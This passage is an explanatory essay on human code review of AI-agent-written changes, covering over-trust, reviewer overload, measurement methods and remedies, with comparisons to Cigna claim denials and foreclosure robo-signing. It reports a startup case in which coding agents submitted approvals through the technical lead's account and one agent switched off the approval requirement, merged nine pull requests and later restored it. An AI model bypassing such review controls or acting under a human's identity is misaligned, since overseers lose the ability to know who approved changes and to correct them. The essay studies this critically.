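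Over-trust alone cannot easily explain this. If misplaced faith in AI were the only reason for skipping checks, most people who skipped them should have had that faith, and almost nobody claimed to. Lack of time, or of the knowledge needed to check, would fit better. Still, the two questions set very different standards. A developer who thinks AI code is right 95% of the time doesn't "fully" trust it, and one who checks nine changes out of ten doesn't "always" check. Some of the unchecked changes were no doubt trivial, and colleagues would review others after the commit. Skitka's students also had a low opinion of their automated aid and still missed its failures, so people can say they distrust a signal and still rely on it too much. The survey rules out the simplest version of over-trust, in which people don't check because they think the code is sure to be right.

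The LeadDev survey also asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. To hold the approver accountable, someone must be able to tell from the records who that was, which was no longer possible at one company.

### Approvals from an account that agents used

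*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses the finances of companies that want to borrow money. Manji was its technical lead and worked with two other engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a firm protects its clients' data, and it wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. From 3 October 2026, GitHub therefore blocked any merge into the main version of the product that lacked a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's.

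By 16 October, 263 pull requests had gone through this gate, not counting automatic updates of outside software. All 263 had a valid approval and a passing check. In 71 of them (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. For 57 of the 71, markers in the code showed that an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary decision by the technical lead.

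Manji designed this workflow himself. He ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and assigned one to review his colleagues' pull requests and submit his approvals. From 28 September, when the team began working under the rule, his account approved 86 pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. Usually, the agent reviewed the code and then ran a script that submitted the approval only if every automated check on the latest version had passed.

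Manji made some of the 71 approval decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, and he left others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so the 71 can't all be counted as proven cases of approval without reading. The study can't show whether he trusted the agents too much, had no time to look, or looked more often than the figure suggests. It does show that every merge can satisfy a two-person rule even though nobody can establish afterwards that two people were involved.

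On 1 October, while the company had suspended its usual rules for an urgent security repair, a script wrongly recorded four merges as having passed CI. It had read a combined status instead of the result of the required test, which had failed on three of the merges and had not started before the fourth. Agents also had enough access to switch the rules off. On 25 September, one removed the approval requirement for administrators. It and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the requirement about two hours later.

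Manji asked both engineers how they reviewed. One gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, and the other gave it 4. The first let agents read the code and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. This can catch false alarms, but when the agents miss a fault, the engineer has no finding to check. Both said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. The first engineer once ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although CI had passed. Reading the diff alone would probably not have exposed that fault.

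Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account. He planned to give them their own accounts and to tell the auditor about the approvals the agents had submitted. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the customers' version of the product. The evidence comes from one small team, and Manji himself set up the process, managed both respondents and wrote the paper with help from Claude. Still, much of what he reports reflects badly on his own procedures, and he checked the merge figures against GitHub's records.

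### Denials and affidavits signed in bulk

Organisations had built workflows around unread approvals long before coding agents existed. ProPublica (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed claim denials without opening the patients' files. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor, who could reject them in batches.

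Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing fifty denials took ten seconds.

This case involves an automated signal as well as a high volume of claims. PxDx may have compared the claims with the list correctly, just as a test can correctly compare a program's output with the expected result. But that comparison didn't establish whether a particular patient needed the treatment, and the evidence for that might have been in the file the doctor didn't open. The doctors' opinion of the program's accuracy explains little, because the workflow let them reject claims without forming one. ProPublica attributed its design to Alan Muney, a doctor who was then a Cigna executive.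 The time per claim therefore resulted from how the company had arranged the work, and it could have employed more doctors or sent them fewer claims.

Cigna disputed the report. It said the system sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and that patients had already received treatment by the time of the review. A US House committee asked the company for information in May 2023, and patients in California sued Cigna that July.

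The American foreclosure scandal of 2010 is a case of people approving documents in high volume with no automated verdict to rely on. To repossess a home, a lender in many states had to give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knew the facts of the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month and had not personally verified what he swore to. If he had done nothing else for eight hours a day, 21 days a month, he would have had about a minute for each document.

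Stephan signed papers that other people had prepared, with no automated check to over-trust. He may have assumed that they had done their work properly, but he signed too many papers to examine each loan carefully. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing", although people signed the papers. GMAC had set up the process, and employees of other large lenders described similar ones. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court called Stephan's affidavit in that case "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice".

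GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other lenders halted foreclosures soon afterwards. In 2012, the five largest companies that managed home loans agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses. The settlement required the companies to base their affidavits on personal knowledge and a review of the records. The signatures had looked valid for years, and their number became known only because homeowners' lawyers questioned under oath the man who had signed them.

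## How reliance on proxy signals is measured

To stop a faulty change, a reviewer has to open the relevant code, notice the fault and object. An approval doesn't show which of these steps the reviewer skipped, and most measures cover only some of them. A measure can also miss a careless approval or make a careful review look careless.

| Measure | Careless approval it can miss | Careful review it can misjudge |
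|---|---|---|
| Approval time against reading speed | She glanced at a change that had waited a day in a queue | She had read a draft beforehand |
| Comments per review | She commented on spacing and skipped the logic | She read everything and found no fault |
| Viewing time | She left the page open during lunch | She read the code in her own editor |
| Log of files opened | She scrolled through the right file without reading it | She tested the running program instead |
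| Eye tracking | She looked at the faulty line while thinking of something else | She knew the code and needed only a short look |
| Reported confidence | She felt sure because the check was green | She read closely and still had doubts |
| Faults found after merge | Nobody has noticed the fault yet | A full reading would not have revealed the fault |
| Planted defects | She looks for the kinds of fault that people usually plant | The planted fault was unusually hard to see |

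### Reading speed, comments and late changes

The reading-speed test asks whether a reviewer had enough time to read the whole change. She cannot have read it all after the pull request opened if

*minutes to approval < changed lines / fastest possible reading speed in lines per minute*

If reviewers are assumed to read at most 100 lines per minute, a 600-line change takes at least six minutes, so an approval after two minutes fails the test. At 400 lines per minute, the minimum is 90 seconds and the same approval passes. A researcher who wants to avoid false accusations has to assume a very high speed, and the test then detects only the most blatant cases. Passing is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the code, because understanding code usually takes much longer than skimming it.

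Reviewsaur sells summaries and quizzes to accompany code changes, so it benefits if readers believe that reviewers often approve code without reading it. Its report *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 public projects and counts 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the diff, or about one for every 153 pull requests. The company nevertheless says that most code review is "a click, not a read", largely because 62% of approvals contained no words. It concedes that a wordless approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code. The number of unread approvals could therefore be much higher than 509 and much lower than the 62% suggests.

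Even trends in comment counts are hard to interpret. In Yu and colleagues' data, for example, the rise in approvals could by itself explain most of the fall in comments.

Comparing the version a reviewer approved with the merged version gives firmer evidence, because the approval did not cover any lines added in between. The blogger Voss describes research on five large projects, presented at the software-maintenance conference ICSME in 2024, in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. Developers added code after approval more often in these cases than when reviewers had commented. This is a second-hand account, and some late additions may be trivial. The comparison also doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the approved version.

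### Viewing time at Meta

Meta measures "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. It added this measure as a safeguard when it set out to reduce "Time In Review", the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer to act. Its engineers had found that developers were less satisfied with code review the longer their slowest quarter of changes took, but Meta (2022) explains that aiming only for speed could encourage rubber-stamping. If rubber-stamping increased, Eyeball Time should fall. Having both measures lets Meta separate waiting from reading, which GitHub's timestamps don't allow.

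One of Meta's own features shows why a safeguard is needed. When a reviewer finishes a change, the software offers her another that she is likely to want to review. After the launch, reviewers took 17% more actions per day, such as commenting on or accepting a change. If their total viewing time stayed the same, the average viewing time per action fell by about 15%. Meta reports no figure for Eyeball Time, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers spent more time looking or less time on each change.

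An average can also hide rubber-stamping. If reviewers first spend 10 minutes on each of ten changes, then later approve seven of ten after one minute each and spend 31 minutes on each of the other three, the average is still 10 minutes, but the median has fallen from 10 minutes to 1. The reviewers may be sensibly concentrating on risky changes, or the three may be the ones that arrived first. Viewing time also depends on the length of the change. If changes become twice as long and viewing time rises by half, reviewers spend a quarter less time on each line.

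Viewing time is more reliable for comparing groups in a randomised test of a tool than for scoring an individual reviewer. Lunch breaks and reading in other programs should distort viewing time about equally in both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the tool. But a reviewer whose manager grades her on viewing time can raise her score by leaving pages open.

A log of each file and trace a reviewer opens shows how she spent her time. A team could list in advance what a reviewer must open to find a particular fault, as psychologists did for the spacecraft simulation. For the refund change, the list would include the code for partial refunds, and a reviewer who spent nineteen of twenty minutes on the help text would score poorly. The log would not show whether she understood what she opened. In the simulation, some people opened every reading on the list but accepted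 a false diagnosis.

### Eye movements and self-reports

Eye tracking shows which part of an open file someone looks at. Researchers mainly study fixations, when the eye rests on one point, and saccades, the jumps between them. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* counts a pause of more than 200 milliseconds as a fixation. It treats short saccades as a sign of detailed reading and long ones as a sign of scanning. Its 32 participants spent more time on code labelled as AI-written, up to 60% more for the more complex sections.

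The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not record whether participants found them and had told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra looking was useful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* also cites an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was presented as machine-generated. A log that recorded only that someone had the pull request open would have missed that shift.

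Eye tracking can also show which proxy signals people look at. In *Beyond the Code Itself*, Ford, Behroozi and colleagues showed 42 students small pull requests for a tic-tac-toe game, each with its author's profile page. In the 20 recordings they analysed, students on average spent 57% of their fixation time on code, 32% on technical signals such as the author's past contributions, and 10% on social signals such as the author's name and picture. Five students spent between 48% and 62% of their time on technical signals. Students also looked at social signals more than they later recalled, so a survey would have underestimated the influence of those signals. The experiment probably drew attention to the profile because participants saw it as part of the task, whereas someone reviewing a close colleague's work has little reason to open it.

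Researchers can't look for one typical eye-movement pattern of inattention. *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), a study of people searching for bugs, notes that inattentive people move their eyes differently in different tasks. Even within one experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found a difference in fixation rate that reversed when they compared each person's successes with that same person's failures. Eye-tracking equipment also limits the number of participants. *How Developers Make Decisions When Choosing Issues and Reviewing Code*, a pilot study of what people look at on GitHub, had thirteen.

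Asking reviewers is much easier, but Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. Each participant's self-rated thoroughness rose and fell with how much they checked, but participants who rated themselves higher than others did not check more. A team could use such ratings to see when a reviewer felt rushed, but not to rank its reviewers.

### Faults found after merge

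Teams most want to prevent the faults that reach customers, but the number of these faults depends on the kind of change as well as on the review. *RADAR*, an online explanation of a paper from Meta, reports on more than 535,000 changes that software reviewed automatically. These changes had one-thirteenth the reversal rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of normal changes. However, they had first passed through a funnel that Meta could make more or less aggressive for each team. If the funnel mostly let through simple changes, both rates would have been low under any kind of review.

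In a hypothetical case, developers reverse one in 1,000 corrections to help pages and one in 50 changes to permissions. Software that reviews only help pages will have one-twentieth the reversal rate of permissions changes, even if it approves every correction without examining it. To compare two forms of review, a team would have to assign similar changes to each, preferably at random.

An investigator can also trace a fault back to its pull request and ask whether a reviewer who read the whole change would have found it. Hindsight makes that judgement unreliable. Someone who already knows that the code sets no limit on partial refunds will notice the omission immediately, and may conclude that any careful reviewer would have too. A fairer test is to give the original change to several developers who don't know about the fault and count how many find it.

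### Planted defects and false alarms

Researchers plant defects in code so that they know which changes are faulty before anyone reviews them. They also need to measure false accusations, because a reviewer who objects to every change will catch every defect. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for reviewing research code, therefore combines a test on planted defects with a rate of false accusations.

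Signal detection theory uses both rates to separate two things that affect a reviewer's decisions. Sensitivity is how well she can tell faulty changes from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence she needs before she objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this approach for studying people who supervise AI. In code review, a hit is an objection to a faulty change and a false alarm is an objection to a sound one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives the usual formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*):

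*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who objects to faulty and sound changes equally often has a *d′* of zero. A higher *c* means the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

In a hypothetical experiment, reviewers who see no CI result flag 70% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones. The *z* values are 0.524 and −0.842, so *d′* is 1.37 and *c* is 0.16. The table compares this result with three possible results for reviewers who see a green check.

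| Reviewers | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CI result | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Green check: they object less | 45% | 7% | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| Green check: they discriminate less | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Green check: they read half and approve the rest unread | 35% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Reviewers who flag 45% of faulty changes and 7% of sound ones can tell the two apart almost as well as reviewers without a CI result, but they object less readily. Reviewers who flag 30% and 20% object to sound changes as often as those without a CI result, but they have not taken in the evidence that distinguishes the faulty ones. Their *c* is still higher, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between faulty and sound changes, and that midpoint moves when the two become harder to tell apart.

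The reviewers in the last row are as sensitive as ever on the half they read and have no sensitivity on the half they skip, so the combined *d′* of 0.90 describes neither half. The formulas cannot detect this mixture, which would show up only in a log of what the reviewers opened.

None of these patterns is enough on its own to identify the cause. Reviewers may object less because the green check reassures them, or because they are busy and each objection means another round of review. Their sensitivity may be low because they thought they didn't need to read the code, or because they didn't have time to.

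Precise estimates also require many reviews. If reviewers judge 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, a *d′* of 1.37 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.99 to 1.75. With fewer reviews, researchers could easily miss a real loss of sensitivity and conclude that only the criterion had changed.

### How much a pass should change the criterion

A higher criterion isn't necessarily a sign of over-trust, because a passing check is evidence that the change is sound. In the earlier example with 100 changes, 20% of all changes were faulty, but only 11.6% of those that passed. Learning that a change has passed therefore raises the odds that it is sound from 4 to 1 to 7.6 to 1. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm stay the same, and the faults that remain are as easy to see as the others, the criterion should rise by

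*justified rise in c = ln(new odds / old odds) / d′*

This gives ln(7.6 / 4) / 1.37, or 0.47. Reviewers who flagged 45% and 7% had raised their criterion by 0.64, so the pass justified nearly three-quarters of the rise. With the weak tests in the same example, which let through 90% of faulty changes, the odds rise only to 4.2 to 1 and the justified increase is 0.04, so almost none of the same rise would be warranted. Researchers would still have to rule out time pressure before calling it over-trust.

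In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without assistance, depending on the design. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the shift.

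In that experiment, a hit meant finding a theme, so a lower criterion meant saying yes on less evidence. In code review, saying yes means objecting to a fault, and a green check would probably raise a reviewer's criterion, so that she needs more evidence before she objects. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. If the same is true of code review, expertise would help a reviewer recognise faults but would not protect her from a signal that makes her less willing to object.

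*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, gives two hypotheses about how an execution trace could affect review. A convincing trace might make errors harder to detect, which would lower *d′*, or its many steps might make the overseer more suspicious, which would lower *c* and lead it to reject more correct work. If a study counted only the errors that an overseer caught, added suspicion could look like better judgement.

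### Separating trust from workload

The experiment suggested earlier, which varies queue length and whether reviewers see a green check, could also show why reviewers inspect less. Each reviewer would work under all four conditions, and a log would record whether she opened the code needed to find each silent defect. The table gives invented results for the share of faulty changes in which reviewers opened that code.

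| Explanation | Light queue, CI hidden | Light queue, pass shown | Heavy queue, CI hidden | Heavy queue, pass shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust only | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Displacement only | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Both, separately | 80% | 65% | 40% | 25% |
| Both, with an interaction | 80% | 75% | 40% | 10% |

If reviewers inspect less code when they see a green check, even with a light queue, that points to over-trust. A drop in inspection under a heavy queue with CI results hidden points to displacement. In that case, inspection should also recover when the experimenter cuts the workload. If it stays low, the reviewer may be tired, or she may have learned from the heavy queue that skipping the code rarely causes trouble. Repeating the light queue after a day's rest would help tell these two explanations apart.

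An interaction means the effect of the green check depends on the workload. In the last row, showing the check reduces inspection by 5 points with a light queue and by 30 with a heavy one, a difference of 25 points. Reviewers with enough time read most changes despite the check, but those who must skip something use the check as permission to skip. Dividing the unread changes into a share due to trust and a share due to workload would then make little sense, since much of the drop in inspection occurs only when reviewers both trust the check and have a heavy queue.

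The opposite interaction can arise simply because inspection is already low. If a heavy queue has reduced inspection to 5%, the green check can reduce it by at most another 5 points, even if reviewers trust it completely. The result also depends on whether researchers compare points or proportions. In the third row, the pass reduces inspection by 15 points under either workload, which is 19% of the original level with a light queue and 38% with a heavy one. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before the experiment.

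The heavy queue should resemble a busy day on a real team. A queue that nobody could finish would guarantee displacement, so the findings would not apply to ordinary work. Hiding the CI result is also difficult, because many reviewers normally see a change only after it has passed. They may assume that a hidden result is a pass, which would make the check seem less influential than it is. The experimenter could tell them that the result is unavailable and include some changes that fail.

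Such an experiment also needs changes without faults, so that researchers can calculate *d′* and *c* for each condition. Each planted fault should appear equally often in all four conditions. If every review were independent, detecting the 25-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 85 changes per condition, or 340 in total. Reviews by the same person are not independent, so the experiment would need more. A large company that already randomises features in its review software could collect enough reviews more easily than a laboratory.

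Even with these precautions, less inspection in the group that saw a pass doesn't by itself establish over-trust. Researchers would have to compare the reduction with how informative the pass is about the changes, as in the calculation of the justified criterion.

### A procedure for a team

The web shop could plant silent defects in its own pull requests to estimate how many its reviewers catch. It should first collect defects from the past year that passed CI and reached customers, and model the planted ones on them. If four in ten of the real defects involved a missing permission rule, 16 of 40 planted defects should too. A developer should confirm that each planted defect passes every automated check. A second developer, who knows that a defect is present but not where, should be able to find it in the material that reviewers will have.

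The mix of faults has to stay the same from one round to the next. Reviewers might catch 8% of the hardest kind and 75% of the easiest, the range that Dissanayake and colleagues found across their tasks. They would then catch about 42% of a set with equal numbers of each and 58% of a set with three easy faults for every hard one, even if they were no more careful.

The team should agree in advance to have faults planted in its pull requests, without knowing when. A coordinator who does no reviewing during the exercise can plant the faults and keep a list of the exact lines outside the project. The coordinator can make these pull requests merge into a holding copy that never reaches customers, because blocking the merge with a failing required check would show a red mark that warns the reviewer. The release software should also reject any version that contains a listed fault, in case the first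 safeguard fails. A public project is a poor place to plant security faults because attackers can read its code.

Planted faults should be rare, because reviewers who keep finding them may start searching for traps. If a team handles 100 changes a week and plants a fault in one of every 50, it needs 20 weeks to collect 40 results. It can get results sooner by planting more faults, but it will then be measuring reviewers who are more alert than usual.

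For each planted fault, the coordinator records the verdict, the files and traces the reviewer opened, the viewing time, the CI status shown on the page and the number of other changes waiting. The team should decide beforehand what counts as a catch. For example, if the planted fault is a missing refund limit, a comment that only requests a clearer variable name doesn't count. Two people who don't know how busy the reviewer was can judge the comments independently. Somebody should also check a sample of the objections to unaltered changes, since some of them will identify real faults.

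After the reviewer gives her verdict, the coordinator tells her about the fault and removes it before the change can merge. The corrected version then needs its own test run and approval, because the earlier approval applied to different code.

Suppose the reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted faults, a catch rate of 60%, and the log shows that they opened the faulty file in 30 cases, including all 24 catches. They then missed ten faults without opening the file and six after opening it. The length of the queue in the ten unopened cases would help show whether lack of time is a plausible explanation, but the team can't be sure unless it randomises the workload.

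Because 40 is a small number, the team should report an interval. If *s* is the share caught and *n* the number planted, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a percentage, gives

*(s + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)*

If a team catches 24 of 40 planted faults, its catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. If it catches only 18 of 40 in the next round, the rate falls to 45%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 37 points to a rise of 7. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the difference may be due to chance. The team would need about 170 planted faults in each round to have an 80% probability of detecting a real fall from 60% to 45%.

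These calculations assume that each review is independent. If the same five people review all 40 changes, the uncertainty is greater than the formula gives, because one unusually careless reviewer can account for many of the misses.

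## Trials and proposals for changing how reviewers work

Psychologists have tested several remedies for over-trust, mostly on people who were not reviewing code. Engineers have proposed many remedies for reviewers' lack of capacity, and Meta has tested one approach in randomised trials.

### Training on failures

In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, half of the students saw the aid fail in training. It missed two of ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave these students feedback after each of three 20-minute units. In the main session, 18% of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 80% of those who had only heard a warning. By the second fault that the aid missed, this advantage had almost disappeared, apparently because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first.

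The practice takes only an hour, but the main session followed immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts for weeks. The effect also carried over only to missed alarms, not to false diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students then checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often when no alarm was sounding. A software team would therefore need separate practice cases for a defect that automated checks miss, a false claim in an agent's summary, and bad advice from an AI reviewer.

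Explaining the errors takes even less effort, and it reduced the number of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed by about a third. The trained students still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions on average, which is consistent with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

### Planted threats in baggage screening

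Airports use planted failures during normal work. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then displays a message that the threat was artificial. This technique, threat image projection, is meant to keep screeners alert to objects they almost never see.

Laboratory results support the idea. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) attributed such misses to people needing more evidence before they reported a target, rather than being less able to tell whether one was there. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay more willing to report targets when they became rare again.

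Real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure how many more its screeners find because of the planted images. The screeners also look directly at the X-ray, without an automated verdict, so the laboratory results concern the rarity of targets, not over-trust in automation. The results are still relevant to code review if defects are also rare in changes with a green check.

A team that already plants defects to measure its reviewers could use them for training too, although the added alertness would distort the measurement.

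### Holding people accountable

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80%, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their decisions. Both aids were wrong often enough for students to notice, whereas CI may be right about dozens of changes in a row.

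Imposing accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that it did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, so conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

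A code reviewer's name is already on the approval, so a team would have to do more to hold her accountable, such as asking her to explain a few of her approvals each month. If the team also judges her by how quickly she clears the queue, she has a reason to check less.

### Deciding before seeing the automated verdict

Other remedies make people think before they can accept the automated answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people who received a simulated AI's advice on replacing ingredients in meals. In one design, people made a decision before seeing the advice. In another, they saw the advice only if they requested it, and in the third, they had to wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that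 reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

A later study suggests that committing to an answer first may simply make people more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. When they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's, they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If code reviewers reacted the same way, they would reject more of an AI reviewer's advice, both good and bad.

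A code-hosting site could hide the CI result until the reviewer has recorded a provisional verdict. None of the code review experiments described earlier tried this. Reviewers would spend time on changes that don't even build. The site couldn't avoid this by showing only failures immediately, because reviewers would soon learn that a change with no failure shown had passed. A team that requires a pass before review begins could hide the list of tests until the reviewer has written down which cases the tests should cover. A reviewer who wrote down "partial refunds" would then notice if no test covered them.

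### Smaller changes and limits on the queue

Teams often ask for smaller changes to reduce the load on reviewers. In the teaching text *Modern Code Review*, Duerschmid writes that reviewers become much less effective once a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines. He cites a study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of that size. That figure also depends on how many pull requests are that size and how many defects they contain, so it doesn't show that reviewers find a larger share of the defects in them.

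Splitting a change also adds overhead. The reviewer in the earlier example can handle five changes in her 120 minutes, spending 2 minutes on the signals and 20 on reading for each. If the agent splits each change into four, she must spend 40 minutes checking twenty sets of signals, which leaves 80 for reading instead of the 100 she needs. Splitting helps her only if it cuts the total reading time by at least a fifth. She may also miss faults that involve two parts, such as a refund limit in one pull request and the partial-refund branch in another. It is also doubtful that small changes merge faster. *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity*, a summary of dissertation research, reports no evidence that they do.

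A limit on open agent pull requests acts on the queue directly. In a steady queue,

*average wait in days = open pull requests / pull requests reviewed per day*

If a reviewer reads five pull requests a day, a new one waits 50 days when 250 are open, but only two days when the number open is limited to ten. The reviewer still reads only five a day, but developers have to decide which changes are worth one of the ten places. They could get around the limit by combining several changes in one pull request, which would undo the effort to keep changes small. If approving a change frees a place, the people waiting for it have a reason to press for quick approvals.

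### Reviewing by risk

A reviewer who can read only three of each day's thirty changes should read the ones most likely to be faulty. Suppose three of the thirty are faulty and she finds half the faults in the changes she reads. She catches an average of 0.15 faults a day if she chooses at random, and an average of one if a risk score puts two of the faulty changes among her three.

Meta has tested a version of this approach. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to estimate how likely a change is to cause an incident. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%, the software assigned an extra reviewer and warned the change's author if they tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. Change authors could dismiss the warning by giving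 a reason, but few did. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

Random assignment makes it likely that the new workflow caused the improvement. However, the 9.56% comes from the same model that selected the changes, so it measures the final code's predicted risk, not how many incidents followed.

Meta's older system for recommending reviewers favoured people who were likely to respond quickly. In a second trial, on more than 5,000 high-risk changes, Paraspatki and colleagues tested a system that gave more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author. The recommended reviewers wrote 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes. The extra comments suggest more engagement, but the extra acceptances could come from careful or careless reviews.

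Other companies use similar tools but have not published trials of them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes one at Uber that estimates the impact of each change and encourages developers to pay more attention to risky ones. Practitioners whose posts Agarwal and colleagues analysed claim that waiting times are shorter when only important changes need human approval than when every change does. However, a "low risk" rating could become another proxy signal. If the model rates the refund change as routine because it edits only four files, the reviewer has one more reason to skip it.

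### Making code cheaper to inspect

If a full reading took 10 minutes instead of 20, the reviewer with thirty changes could read six instead of three. Much of that time goes into working out what a change is for. Greiler points out in *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation* that colleagues still need this time even if the author has checked the code carefully and it is good.

Looney, in *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die*, proposes that people agree on the main decisions before an agent writes the code. The reviewer would then get those decisions, a description of the implementation, evidence of testing and a quick way to check the change herself. He offers this as an opinion and gives no trial results. If an agent writes the description, it is a proxy signal. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, a display that was easier to follow barely improved people's accuracy and may have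 made them more confident in wrong answers.

Letting reviewers quickly test the program itself carries less of this risk. The refund change could come with a running copy of the shop and a sample order for €5,000. Within a minute, the reviewer could try a partial refund and see that the limit is missing, without relying on anyone's description.

### When a remedy meets the other cause

A remedy for over-trust can make displacement worse. In the table, both reviewers have 120 minutes. One has five changes a day but reads only one, because she trusts the green check. The other has thirty changes and reads as many as she can. The prompt adds a minute to each change, which takes five minutes from the first reviewer and thirty from the second.

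| Remedy | Trusting reviewer, five changes | Overloaded reviewer, thirty changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reads 1 | Reads 3 |
| Prompt to decide before seeing CI | Reads up to 5 | Reads 1 |
| Limit of five changes a day | Reads 1 | Reads 5, while 25 more wait |

The prompt uses half an hour of the overloaded reviewer's day, so she has time to read one change instead of three. The limit gives her enough time but doesn't help the trusting reviewer, who had 90 minutes to spare and didn't use them. Accountability, like the prompt, doesn't solve the overloaded reviewer's lack of time. If she must answer for her accuracy, she can protect herself by refusing to approve changes she hasn't read, but only if her manager accepts the delay.

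### Three ways to assign responsibility

Romanchuk and Bondar think that better tools and training only postpone overload, so they see three options for an organisation that has reached that point, each with a drawback.

The organisation can limit how many agents work in parallel so that *G* stays within *H*. Reviewers can then understand what they approve and answer for it, but the organisation gives up much of the speed it wanted from agents.

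It can also make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system instead of for single decisions. At the web shop, one developer might answer for everything that happens to refunds, regardless of who approved the individual changes. This requires new roles and a willingness to accept some faults. Suppose 5% of all changes are faulty, and the owner of a batch of 150 reads 15 chosen at random and notices half of the faults in them. The batch contains 7 or 8 faults on average, but the owner has only about a 32% chance of finding at least one.

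The owner therefore needs controls that work even when nobody has found the fault. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the problem to high-frequency trading. After automated decisions outpaced human oversight there, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading in a crisis. The shop could stop all refunds if the day's total exceeded €2,000. This would cap the loss, though the missing limit would still need to be fixed.

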